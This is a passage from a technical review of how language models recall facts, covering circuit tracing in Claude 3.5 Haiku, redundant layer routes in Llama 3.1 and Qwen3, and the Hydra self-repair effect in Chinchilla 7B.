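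The classifiers reached about 90% accuracy on five relations when they used the heads' separate outputs and five training examples of each relation. Classifiers that used the combined attention output reached 75–87%. With only one example of each relation, the combined output did better, giving 59–66% compared with 38–43% for the separate outputs.

With 16 relations, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to 67–72%, but scores differed widely between relations. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B, next to the number of different answers each relation has in the Wikidata database.

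| Relation | Different answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| constellation | 88 | 99% |
| voice type | 96 | 91% |
| sport | 2,170 | 76% |
| crosses (as a bridge crosses a river) | 15,572 | 90% |
| part of | 576,931 | 40% |
| spouse | 826,642 | 41% |
| follows | 1,706,612 | 70% |

Relations with few possible answers were generally easier to identify, although "crosses" and "follows" were easier than their number of possible answers would suggest. Popovič and Färber also counted how many heads supplied 95% of the evidence behind the classifier's decisions. The relations it identified most precisely tended to rely on fewer heads, although the sample was only 16 relations. Constellation, competition class and voice type had the highest precision, so they are the most likely to be concentrated in a few heads, while spouse and "part of" are more likely to be spread across many.

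Family relations may be hard to identify because several hold between the same two people. If Ann's mother is Eve, Eve's child is Ann, and the model may represent both facts at once. The classifier can also learn from telltale words, such as "bridge" for "crosses". Popovič and Färber found that only 5–8% of its errors clearly fitted that explanation.

These results show that the outputs of individual heads in newer models carry information about the relation. The classifiers don't use the logits, so the results don't establish whether those heads promote possible answers, as relation heads do in Pythia. The concentration in a few heads is a property of the classifier, and the language model may use more heads or different ones.

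### Tracing features instead of heads

Heads and MLPs are awkward units for this kind of analysis because each does many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to work with smaller units.

They train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using millions of features, only about a hundred of which are active at any token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, whose nodes are the active features and whose edges show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The total input to a feature $t$ is

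$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. (The sum also includes inputs from token embeddings and error terms.) To make the inputs add up in this way, the researchers hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at their values from the actual run. Feature $t$ becomes active only if $h_t$ exceeds a threshold.

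The imitation is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but without high confidence. The largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts. For the graph of a particular prompt, they add uninterpretable error terms that make up the difference exactly. They also prune the graph, which typically removes nine-tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

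### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The answer requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

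In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both sets then support a group of features that promotes the word "Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts to the answer alongside this two-step route. The Texas and capital-naming features resemble the two contributions in Pythia-2.8b, one from the subject and one from the kind of answer requested.

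The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the real model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

| Group inhibited | Effect on other features | New completions |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "Austin" weaken, capital-naming barely changes | other state capitals |
| the word "capital" | capital-naming and "Austin" weaken, Texas barely changes | – |
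| capital-naming | – | words that are not capitals |

(A dash marks an outcome that I leave out of this comparison.)

The completions are what the score formula would predict. Without the contribution from Dallas, the model still favours capitals, but little raises Austin's score above the others. It stops giving a capital when the push toward capitals is removed. Because "capital" comes before "Dallas" in this prompt, the vector at "Dallas" could have depended on the question, which was impossible in the Pythia prompts. Yet inhibiting "capital" hardly changed the Texas features.

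Lindsey and colleagues also replaced Texas with California by inhibiting the Texas features and activating features they had found in a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The California result is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, since activating California features in a prompt about Dallas should not otherwise produce "Sacramento".

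It is less clear that the contributions simply add up. Suppose a feature promoting "Austin" has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from Texas and 3 from the capital-naming group. It is active with both inputs but contributes nothing with only one. In Pythia-2.8b, by contrast, a relation head keeps promoting countries after the subject's direct contribution disappears. The "Austin" features are in the part that imitates the model's MLPs, so MLPs in this model seem to help select the specific answer. That is closer to what Yan and Jia found in larger models than to the behaviour of the MLPs in Pythia-2.8b, which favoured Niger over France. The interventions don't show how much of Austin's logit depends on features that need both inputs and how much comes from separate contributions.

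Setting features to negative values pushes the model away from their usual effect rather than just removing them. The method also guarantees that features in layers before a chosen point respond as the graph predicts, so some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues consider the changes in the model's output the most important evidence. They report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

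### The same prompt traced through heads

The graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to one token rather than another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model must form the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had little influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affected where heads attended.

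This gap matters for factual recall because it could make the relation's influence look more separate from the subject's than it is. Suppose the word "capital" makes a head attend to Dallas and retrieve facts about it, as in the query account by Geva and colleagues. The graph would show the information arriving from Dallas but not how "capital" helped retrieve it.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace this missing part. Before the softmax, the attention score between a reading position $d$ and a source position $s$ is

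$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the vectors at the two positions and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Both vectors are sums of the outputs of earlier components, so the score splits into contributions from those components. Franco and colleagues rank the contributions by their influence on the final attention weight and remove them, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold. They treat the removed contributions as the causes of the head's attention, and repeat the process for the earlier heads involved.

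They applied this to the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, which also answers "Austin". Head 3 in layer 16 combines "capital" with the final word, "is". The MLP in layer 17 then adds a signal at "is" that directs head 5 in layer 18 toward geographic associations. That head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to "is", where two later MLPs and another head reinforce it.

Here the final token queries the subject, much as Geva and colleagues described. Chughtai and colleagues saw this only rarely in Pythia-2.8b. In Gemma, several components also support the answer after the head has fetched it, so a model can both query the subject and add up contributions from several components. The same holds for a second trace, in which the prompt first gives Jordan's sport as an example and then asks for Tom Brady's. Several heads move "football" to the final token, and two MLPs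 reinforce it.

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku includes a step for Texas, but the account of Gemma's trace does not. Gemma may still perform that step, because the method used on it follows the causes of attention and would miss computations that put "Austin" into the vector at "Dallas" without affecting where a head attends. The graphs can show such computations, but not why a head attends where it does. It is also possible that the two models solve the problem differently. Only using both methods on one model could separate these explanations. This is possible with the library Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which can draw graphs for popular open models.

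The descriptions of the signals, including "geographic associations", are also uncertain. Language models wrote and checked them. On a different task, the description passed a statistical test for only 31% of Gemma's signals, compared with 63% for GPT-2 Small.

### Which parts of the additive account have newer evidence

The best evidence from newer models is for the separation between subject and relation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, inhibiting the contribution of either the subject or the relation produces the kind of wrong answer that the other alone would favour. Information about the relation also appears in the outputs of individual heads in Llama and Qwen3. But the Claude evidence comes mainly from one prompt and its variations, and the Llama and Qwen3 evidence involves no intervention.

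The evidence for the more specific claims about Pythia-2.8b still comes from older models. The studies of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Claude described here did not sort heads into subject, relation and mixed heads, measure each group's share of the answer's logit, or cut each group's direct path in turn. They also did not test whether the MLPs at the final token promote all answers of the requested kind. Pythia-6.9b already departs from the simplest version of the account, because the subject influences what its relation heads write. A larger model could still add up many contributions to reach its answer, even if few of them came from the subject or the relation alone.

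## Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B: several layer routes to the same fact

The subject's contribution to the answer depends on earlier processing at the subject's own tokens, a stage called subject enrichment. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must take part in this stage. For each prompt, they looked for a list of layers that could process the subject on their own and still let the model answer correctly. They call such a list an attribute-computation path, shortened here to "route".

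Here, a layer means its attention heads and MLP together. A route skips layers only at the subject's tokens, and the other tokens still pass through every layer.

### Locking the subject's vectors

One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". They first find the layer after which the subject needs no further processing. For this they use an operation called lock, which copies the subject's vectors from the output of one layer into all later layers:

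$$O^{(e,\ell+k)} \leftarrow O^{(e,\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

Here $O^{(e,\ell)}$ stands for the vectors at the subject's tokens, $e$, after layer $\ell$. The experiment locks the embeddings, then the output of each layer in turn, until the model's top token is the right answer again. If the locked layer is too early, the model answers with something generic, such as "The". In the Merkel example, layer 9 is the first that gives "German".

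Locking stops the processing at Merkel's name, but later heads and MLPs still run at the final token and can transform what they read from the name. The locked vectors may already contain "German", or they may only identify Merkel well enough for later layers to supply it. The test therefore supports a weaker claim than Hochman and colleagues' conclusion that the attribute is fully available when the vectors are locked.

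### Isolating a route

To find out which of the layers up to 9 the model needs, Hochman and colleagues use a counterfactual prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". The two subjects must be of the same type, have the same number of tokens and stand in the same positions. The operation called isolate then sends Merkel's vectors only through the layers on the route. For a route through layers 4 and 8, the layers receive the following at the subject's tokens:

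| Layers | Input at the subject's tokens |
|---|---|
| before 4 | Bill Gates's vectors |
| 4 | Merkel's embeddings |
| 5 to 7 | Bill Gates's vectors |
| 8 | the output of layer 4 |

Later tokens can attend to the subject at every layer, including the skipped ones. If the answer depended on information about Merkel from layers 5 to 7, the model would get information about Gates instead and would probably answer "English".

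The search for a route is greedy. It takes the longest jump that works at each step and never goes back. A jump works only if the model answers correctly both when the remaining layers process the subject as usual and when the subject's vectors are locked after layer 9. In the example, a jump from the embeddings into layer 5 produces "English". Layer 4 is the highest layer that still gives "German", so it becomes the first layer of the route. The longest jump that works from there leads to layer 8. The search ends at layer 9, or earlier if locking the newest layer on the route already gives the answer.

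Hochman and colleagues call this route minimal because removing any of its layers should lose the answer. A minimal route need not be the shortest, and a fact can have several. To look for another, they repeat the search without the limit at layer 9. The limited search gives the primary route, and the unlimited search gives the alternative route.

### Primary, alternative and hybrid routes

Both searches used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model, each with a single-token answer that the model got right. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen3 8B has 36. The table gives averages.

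| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the route ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Length of the route | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

(The two values of 7.97 for Qwen are a coincidence. Layer numbers start at 0 and the length includes the embedding, so a route that ends at layer 7.97 has 9.97 possible steps, of which it skips two. The figures for Qwen's alternative routes don't fit this sum exactly.)

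Llama needs about five layers to process a typical subject and Qwen about seven, although for some prompts processing continued to layer 15 or even 20. At least one layer before the last needed one was unnecessary in 78.6% of Qwen's primary routes but only 33.1% of Llama's, so the "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen much better than Llama.

Most of these prompts put the relation before the subject, unlike the Pythia-2.8b prompts about the Colosseum. A layer processing "Merkel" can therefore already use the information from "mother tongue", so a route may prepare only the requested attribute instead of loading many. Hochman and colleagues saw no strong difference in the few prompts that put the subject first, except that Llama's routes ended later.

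The second search found a different route for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. Routes count as different if their lists of layers are not identical, so they may overlap. The alternative routes end deeper, partly because the search jumps as far as it can and the second search has no early limit. They are also longer, even though the search can skip layers. The greedy method may cause this, since a long first jump can land in a layer that requires more steps afterwards.

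Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, offer a reason why a layer can use input from a layer several places below its usual predecessor. In Llama2-7B, skipping one middle layer or swapping two neighbouring ones did little harm, whereas skipping the earliest layers was catastrophic. The vectors in the middle layers were also similar to one another. Sun and colleagues infer that these layers represent information in the same way, so each can use the output of another. But the layers don't all perform the same computation, since replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did more damage than skipping them.

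A layer that one fact can skip may be necessary for another. Hochman and colleagues found that different relations used different sets of layers. Broad categories such as continents sometimes needed fewer layers than specific facts such as a company's headquarters, but the ranking of relations by the number of layers needed differed between the two models, and between primary and alternative routes.

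Parts of two routes can sometimes be combined. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a primary route to the end of the alternative route for the same prompt and tested whether this hybrid gave the right answer. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, so in these cases the later layers of one route could use a vector produced by the other. No tested hybrid worked for the remaining prompts, which suggests that the intermediate vectors of the two routes are usually not interchangeable.

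### Overwriting the finished vectors

Hochman and colleagues also tested how much the answer depends on the vectors at the end of a route. They left the route intact but replaced the subject's vectors in all later layers with those from the counterfactual prompt. In three other tests, they kept the route's final vectors and changed what the other layers received. The table shows how often the model stopped giving the right answer.

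| Input at the subject's tokens | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other subject in all layers after the route | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Finished vectors after the route, other subject before | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Finished vectors on and after the route, other subject in skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
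| Finished vectors in all layers | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The first row shows that when a route ends, the information the model needs from the subject has not yet reached the final token. The lock test shows that this information needs no further processing at Merkel's name. However, the overwriting replaces Merkel with Bill Gates, whose own answer then competes with hers. With an uninformative replacement, the model might have lost Merkel's answer less often.

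In the other rows, the finished vectors were often not enough by themselves. With the wrong subject in the earlier layers, Llama lost the answer on 44.5% of prompts even though the later layers received the finished vectors from the primary route. Some of these failures may come from the unusual inputs. In Qwen, putting the finished vectors in every layer did more harm than leaving the wrong subject in the early ones, probably because early layers don't normally receive such vectors.

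Another reason is that later tokens read the subject before the route ends. To test this, Hochman and colleagues gave a route layer the other subject's input but restored its normal output at the subject's tokens. The route could then continue as before, while later tokens read the wrong subject at that layer. In Llama, this change made the model lose the answer at one or more layers in 50.1% of primary routes and 80.6% of alternative ones, compared with 63.8% and 82.4% in Qwen. About 15% of all routes needed the right subject at layer 0, which surprised the researchers because the attribute should not yet be available there. Later tokens may need simpler information from that layer, such as the words in the name.

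### How many routes can lead to one necessary state

Several routes can lead to a single state that the answer requires. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, either of two components, A and B, can activate a third, C, and the output depends only on C. Corrupting A or B alone leaves the output intact, but corrupting C destroys it. In the Merkel example, A and B would be two ways of processing her name, and C would be the vectors that the final token reads.

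The match is loose in one respect, because Hochman and colleagues overwrite the vectors at the end of each route and don't compare the vectors that two routes produce. Alternative routes end at much deeper layers, and their vectors may differ considerably as long as each leads to "German". The answer requires an adequate vector at the subject, but not one particular vector or layer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this could explain why editing one layer can change a fact that seems to be stored in another.

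Overwriting also doesn't reveal what the vectors contribute, because a state can affect the answer either by containing the knowledge or by directing later layers toward it, as Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Parameters to Answers*. They found evidence of the second role in Qwen-2.5-3B, using questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They took the vector at the end of the question, removed the part they had linked to continents, and identified a direction in the remainder that distinguished Kenya from another country. Reversing the vector along that direction changed both the answer and the continent information in later layers. Their experiment concerns the end of the question, so it doesn't settle which role Merkel's vectors play.

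To see what these vectors contain, Hochman and colleagues copied the subject's vectors from each layer of a route into a different prompt that asks the model to describe something, and checked whether the model wrote out the subject's full name. It did so for only 12.9% of primary routes in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The vectors can therefore support a fact about Merkel even when this method can't recover her full name, though another method might.

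### Replacing a route and removing part of a sum

This redundancy differs from the addition described in Pythia-2.8b, where subject heads and relation heads both promote Italy, so removing either lowers Italy's logit. If one route can fully replace another, the logit stays the same when either is removed alone.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, separated interchangeable inputs from summed ones in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two inputs to the same component. The model had to choose correctly between two names. Removing one input had little effect when they had classified the inputs as interchangeable. For inputs they had classified as summed, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Interchangeable inputs almost always came from components with the same function, while summed inputs tended to combine functions from different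 layers. The distinction suits factual recall, where two routes do the same job for the subject but the subject and the relation contribute different information.

Hochman and colleagues cannot apply this test because they record only whether the right token ranks first. In the simple score formula, a route determines how much the subject contributes. The earlier example had scores of 10 for Italy and 6 for Albania, with the subject contributing 4 of Italy's points. If an alternative route supplied only 1 of those 4 points, Italy would still lead by 7 to 6, and that route would count as working in the search.

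Addition alone can produce several minimal routes. Suppose four layers each add 2 to the lead of "German" over "English", and the total must exceed 3 to overcome other influences. Any two layers are enough but one is not, so each of the six possible pairs is a minimal route.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar pattern in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each prompt required two facts, such as one linking *The Lion King* to Simba and another linking Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 MLP neurons from a question about the intermediate answer into the two-fact prompt, which often made the model say "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons and found that the neurons' separate effects roughly added up, although a subset's effect was on average about a fifth smaller than the sum. In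 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The pattern is still what we would expect from addition, since several different groups can more easily overcome a small lead. These neurons were at the final token, so the result shows only that contributions can be nearly additive and still offer alternatives, not that this explains the routes at the subject.

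Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. A large network has so many possible combinations of contributions that some very different ones must have nearly the same sum. If the right answer has a large enough lead, the small differences between these sums don't change the model's answer. In GPT-2, they found two sets of connections that each performed the name task perfectly in isolation, although the sets shared only 4.1% of their combined connections.

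### What the search leaves uncertain

The depth of the alternative routes depends on the Bill Gates vectors in the skipped layers. Hochman and colleagues repeated the searches but gave each skipped layer the vectors that had entered the most recent route layer. The routes ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Their lengths hardly changed, so the number of steps is a firmer result than their location. Hochman and colleagues suspect that the wrong subject forces the model to finish earlier to override the conflicting information.

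The greedy search also misses routes because it tries only two limits and follows one sequence of jumps for each, so the true number of routes could be much larger. It may also keep unnecessary layers, because it rejects a jump without checking whether skipping more layers afterwards would make it work. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, found that additional skipping can help. Choosing the best layers to skip for each question raised the accuracy of the base version of their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on easy science questions from 45.6% to 89.2%. Their search used the right answers to choose which layers to skip, so it probably also selected some lucky guesses.

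Two different sets of layers may still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five Pythia models. The circuits' structure varied with how common the tokens were, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. They found no reliable evidence of different computations, and attribute the variation to a greedy method that selects among interchangeable connections. The primary and alternative routes could likewise carry out much the same computation, especially where hybrids work.

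Hochman and colleagues don't know whether a model uses its alternative routes when nobody intervenes. The deeper layers might enrich the subject in normal runs, or their ability to do so might be left over from training. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the alternative sets of connections they found in GPT-2 are active in normal operation. But they identified each set by zeroing the other connections, which shows that the set is sufficient but not how much the intact model relies on it.

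*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, layers in the second half affect computations at later tokens less than layers in the first half do. Processing at the subject can influence the answer only through later tokens, so the deepest routes are less likely to play a large role, although the study used maths problems instead of factual prompts. The lock test gives more direct evidence, because it removes all later processing of the subject and leaves the top answer unchanged. Those layers could still make a smaller contribution, which would appear only in the answer's logit.

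## Chinchilla 7B: later layers offset the removal of an attention layer

Hochman and colleagues recorded only whether the right token ranked first, so they could not see smaller changes in its logit. McGrath and colleagues measured the logit itself. They also intervened at the prompt's final token, where the contributions to the answer add up, instead of at the subject. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from a Google DeepMind family that dates from 2022.

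"The Hydra Effect" began as an attempt to automate ablation experiments, in which a program removes components one after another and infers the role of each from how the output changes. This method proved unreliable because many layers that clearly promoted the answer seemed to matter little when removed.

### Two measures that disagree

One would expect the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also impair later layers that rely on its output.

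In Chinchilla 7B, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, and the two were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. The early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect because they mostly prepare information for other layers. The later layers are harder to explain, because an attention layer there may add a lot to the answer's logit, yet removing it may lower that logit only slightly.

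McGrath and colleagues took both measurements on the token with the highest logit in the intact run, after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. This token is usually the right answer on prompts the model completes correctly, but the method would work equally well on a wrong answer.

### Comparing every later layer before and after

The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues built to test model editing. One prompt is about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner professionally plays. The full dataset has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 of them, probably the same ones Geva and colleagues used to test GPT-2 XL.

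Not all of these prompts test recall. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected the 1,209 prompts and judged that GPT-2 XL probably answers 510 from surface cues, such as a name that sounds Swedish. They also thought the model was unlikely to have memorised the answers to 365 prompts, because the subjects are too obscure. Chinchilla 7B is larger and may know more of the answers, but some of its correct answers are probably guesses too.

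For each prompt, the experimenters ran the model normally and recorded how much every attention layer and MLP contributed directly to the top token's logit. They then resample-ablated one layer at the final token, ran the later layers on the changed activations, and recorded the contributions again. The ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero when averaged over the 15 alternative prompts.

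In one example, removing attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20. The other later attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less after the removal.

McGrath and colleagues call this response of the attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They admit that the name is not quite accurate, because sometimes only one layer's contribution grows and, unlike the Hydra, the network usually ends up somewhat worse off.

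They also describe the layers as loosely coupled, because removing one changed the contributions of only a few others. But a later layer may still have depended on information from layer 18 if layer 20 also replaced that information. Testing this would require removing several layers at once.

### The compensatory effect

To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in all later layers. Here $\mathrm{DE}$ stands for a layer's direct contribution to the logit, so it is positive when the layer promotes the token. If the experimenter removes the attention output of layer $k$, the compensatory effect is

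$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(m^l), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{DE} = \mathrm{DE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_{\text{intact}}$$

The first sum covers the later attention layers and the second covers the MLPs. The second starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP comes after its attention. With a constant $\sigma$ and a replacement that contributes nothing, the logit changes by

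$$-\mathrm{DE}(a^k) + \mathrm{CE}$$

In the following invented example, attention layer 18 contributes 2.0 to Italy's logit.

| Component | Intact | Layer 18 removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Late MLPs | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Everything else | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Italy's logit | 8.0 | 7.4 | −0.6 |

The compensatory effect is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, or 70% of the 2.0 that layer 18 contributed, so Italy loses only 0.6. Ranking layers by total effect alone would put layer 18 below a layer that contributes 0.8 and whose removal causes no change in later layers. The losses that Chughtai and colleagues measured in Pythia-2.8b correspond to the 2.0, because they prevented later components from changing in response.

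### Taking over and suppressing less

The two parts of the 1.4 have different explanations, although they look alike in the sum. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a toy model, in which a component outputs $x$, normally equal to an input $u$, and a later component adds $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In pure self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is set to zero, so the result is $u$ either way. In pure erasure, $f = -x$, so the result is always zero. Removing $x$ changes nothing in either case, but in pure erasure $x$ never influenced the result.

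In real models, erasure is partial. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. If $x$ is 2.0, the later component subtracts 1.4, so the answer's logit rises by only 0.6. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.6.

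No component in this example holds a second copy of the fact. Saying that the network restored 1.4 logits is also misleading, because the other component had cancelled them before they could affect the answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found components in four newer models that also oppose the answer before any ablation.

Removing the later component as well would distinguish the two explanations. The table shows how much the answer's logit would change if the offset of 1.4 came entirely from one source.

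| Removed | A later attention layer takes over | A later MLP suppresses less |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer only | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Later component only | 0 | +1.4 |
| Both | −2.0 | −0.6 |

McGrath and colleagues did not run such double ablations, but they measured the attention layers and MLPs separately. Changes in later attention played a considerably larger part when they removed early layers than when they removed later ones. By layer 22, the removed contribution predicted the MLPs' response much better than it predicted attention's. At layer 23, almost the entire response came from MLPs that suppressed the top token less.

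### What the 92% and the 70% measure

For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted its direct contribution on every prompt against the compensatory effect of removing it, and fitted a straight line. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, so that layer's contribution on a prompt predicts the later layers' response quite accurately.

The slope of the line measures the size of the offset, while the 92% is the share of the variance that the line explains. If later layers always offset exactly half of a layer's contribution, the line would explain all of the variance, but half of the contribution would still be lost. The slope was below 1 for every layer after the 13th, so removing any of these layers still lowered the logit on average. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the attention layers and MLPs together offset about 70% of the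 loss.

The 92% is mostly evidence about the MLPs, because they produced nearly all of the response at layer 23, although the paper at one point attributes the figure to the Hydra effect. An MLP that subtracts a fixed fraction of what an earlier layer wrote would produce the same kind of straight line. The evidence that attention layers compensate for one another comes from layers where the relationship is less regular.

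The fit was poor for the first and last layers. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly, so there is little to offset. The last layers have few or no layers after them that could offset their removal.

Neither figure tells us how often the model changed its answer, because McGrath and colleagues did not report the runner-up's logit.

### Why an MLP might suppress the answer

A network may learn to lower the logit of a token that is usually right because doing so corrects overconfidence. Suppose the top token is right on 90% of prompts of some kind, and the model always gives the remaining probability to the right alternative. The average loss is 0.47 if the model gives the top token 99%, but only 0.33 if it gives it 90%. Training would then favor an MLP that slightly lowers the top token's logit.

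*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports suppression neurons at the very end of GPT-2 models that may serve this purpose, and connects them with the MLPs in Chinchilla 7B. McGrath and colleagues do not settle whether the Chinchilla MLPs recalibrate the output, because they tracked only one token per prompt.

Suppression also occurs in newer models, though it does not always help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that the last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B suppress the correct answer when the model counts characters in a word. On average, the MLP in the second-to-last layer removed about 4% of the probability, the attention heads in the last layer 9%, and the last MLP 8%. On another task, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found no suppressing MLP in the late layers. The late MLPs mostly reinforced what attention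 had written.

Neighbouring layers show a related pattern. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. MLPs did most of the reversing. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the reversal grew or shrank almost in proportion.

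This happened mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers and involved the whole vector, not just the answer's logit, so it differs from the Chinchilla 7B finding. But it makes it less surprising that later layers offset part of an earlier contribution in a normal run.

In Pythia-2.8b, the MLPs at the final token raised the right answer relative to the average token, whereas the late MLPs in Chinchilla 7B lowered it by the same measure. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Chughtai and colleagues added up the effects of all the MLPs, and early ones that promote countries could outweigh late ones that suppress the leading country.

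### Dropout and other possible causes

Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero, so that the network learns not to rely too heavily on any of them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had suspected that dropout caused a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads became active after they disabled the usual ones.

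Chinchilla 7B's developers trained it without dropout or any method that skips layers at random, but its later layers still compensated for the removed attention layer, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues say that they disproved the hypothesis that dropout causes compensation, which is right if it is meant as a general explanation. Dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

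It is unclear how a network trained without dropout benefits from being able to compensate for a missing layer. Layers aren't removed in ordinary use, so the ability seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that it helps during training, because updates may occasionally damage a component and a network that can compensate would lose less performance. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that they have not tested it.

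The conjecture is needed mainly to explain the attention layers that take over for the removed one. Suppression can be useful in every normal run, for instance by correcting overconfidence. If so, the offset after an ablation is a side effect and doesn't require a mechanism for handling damage.

Another explanation for the Hydra effect is hierarchical structure in the process that generates the training data. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) links the two in toy models, where it tracked the effect as it emerged by zeroing layers and single heads at regular intervals during training. If this also holds for large models, they may develop the effect without being damaged during training.

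### What whole layers conceal

Removing an attention layer disables all of its heads. If layer 18 contained both a subject head that promotes Italy and a relation head that promotes countries, the experiment could not show which loss the later layers had offset. They might restore the promotion of countries in general but not the promotion of Italy specifically.

The response is just as hard to interpret, because an attention layer's contribution can increase without there being a second source for the fact. In the invented example, layer 20 rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The original 0.5 could be the sum of one head that adds 1.5 and another that subtracts 1.0. If the second head now subtracts only 0.5, the layer's total rises to 1.0 although no head promotes Italy any more than before. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head of this second kind in GPT-2 Small,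 which lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers already predict.

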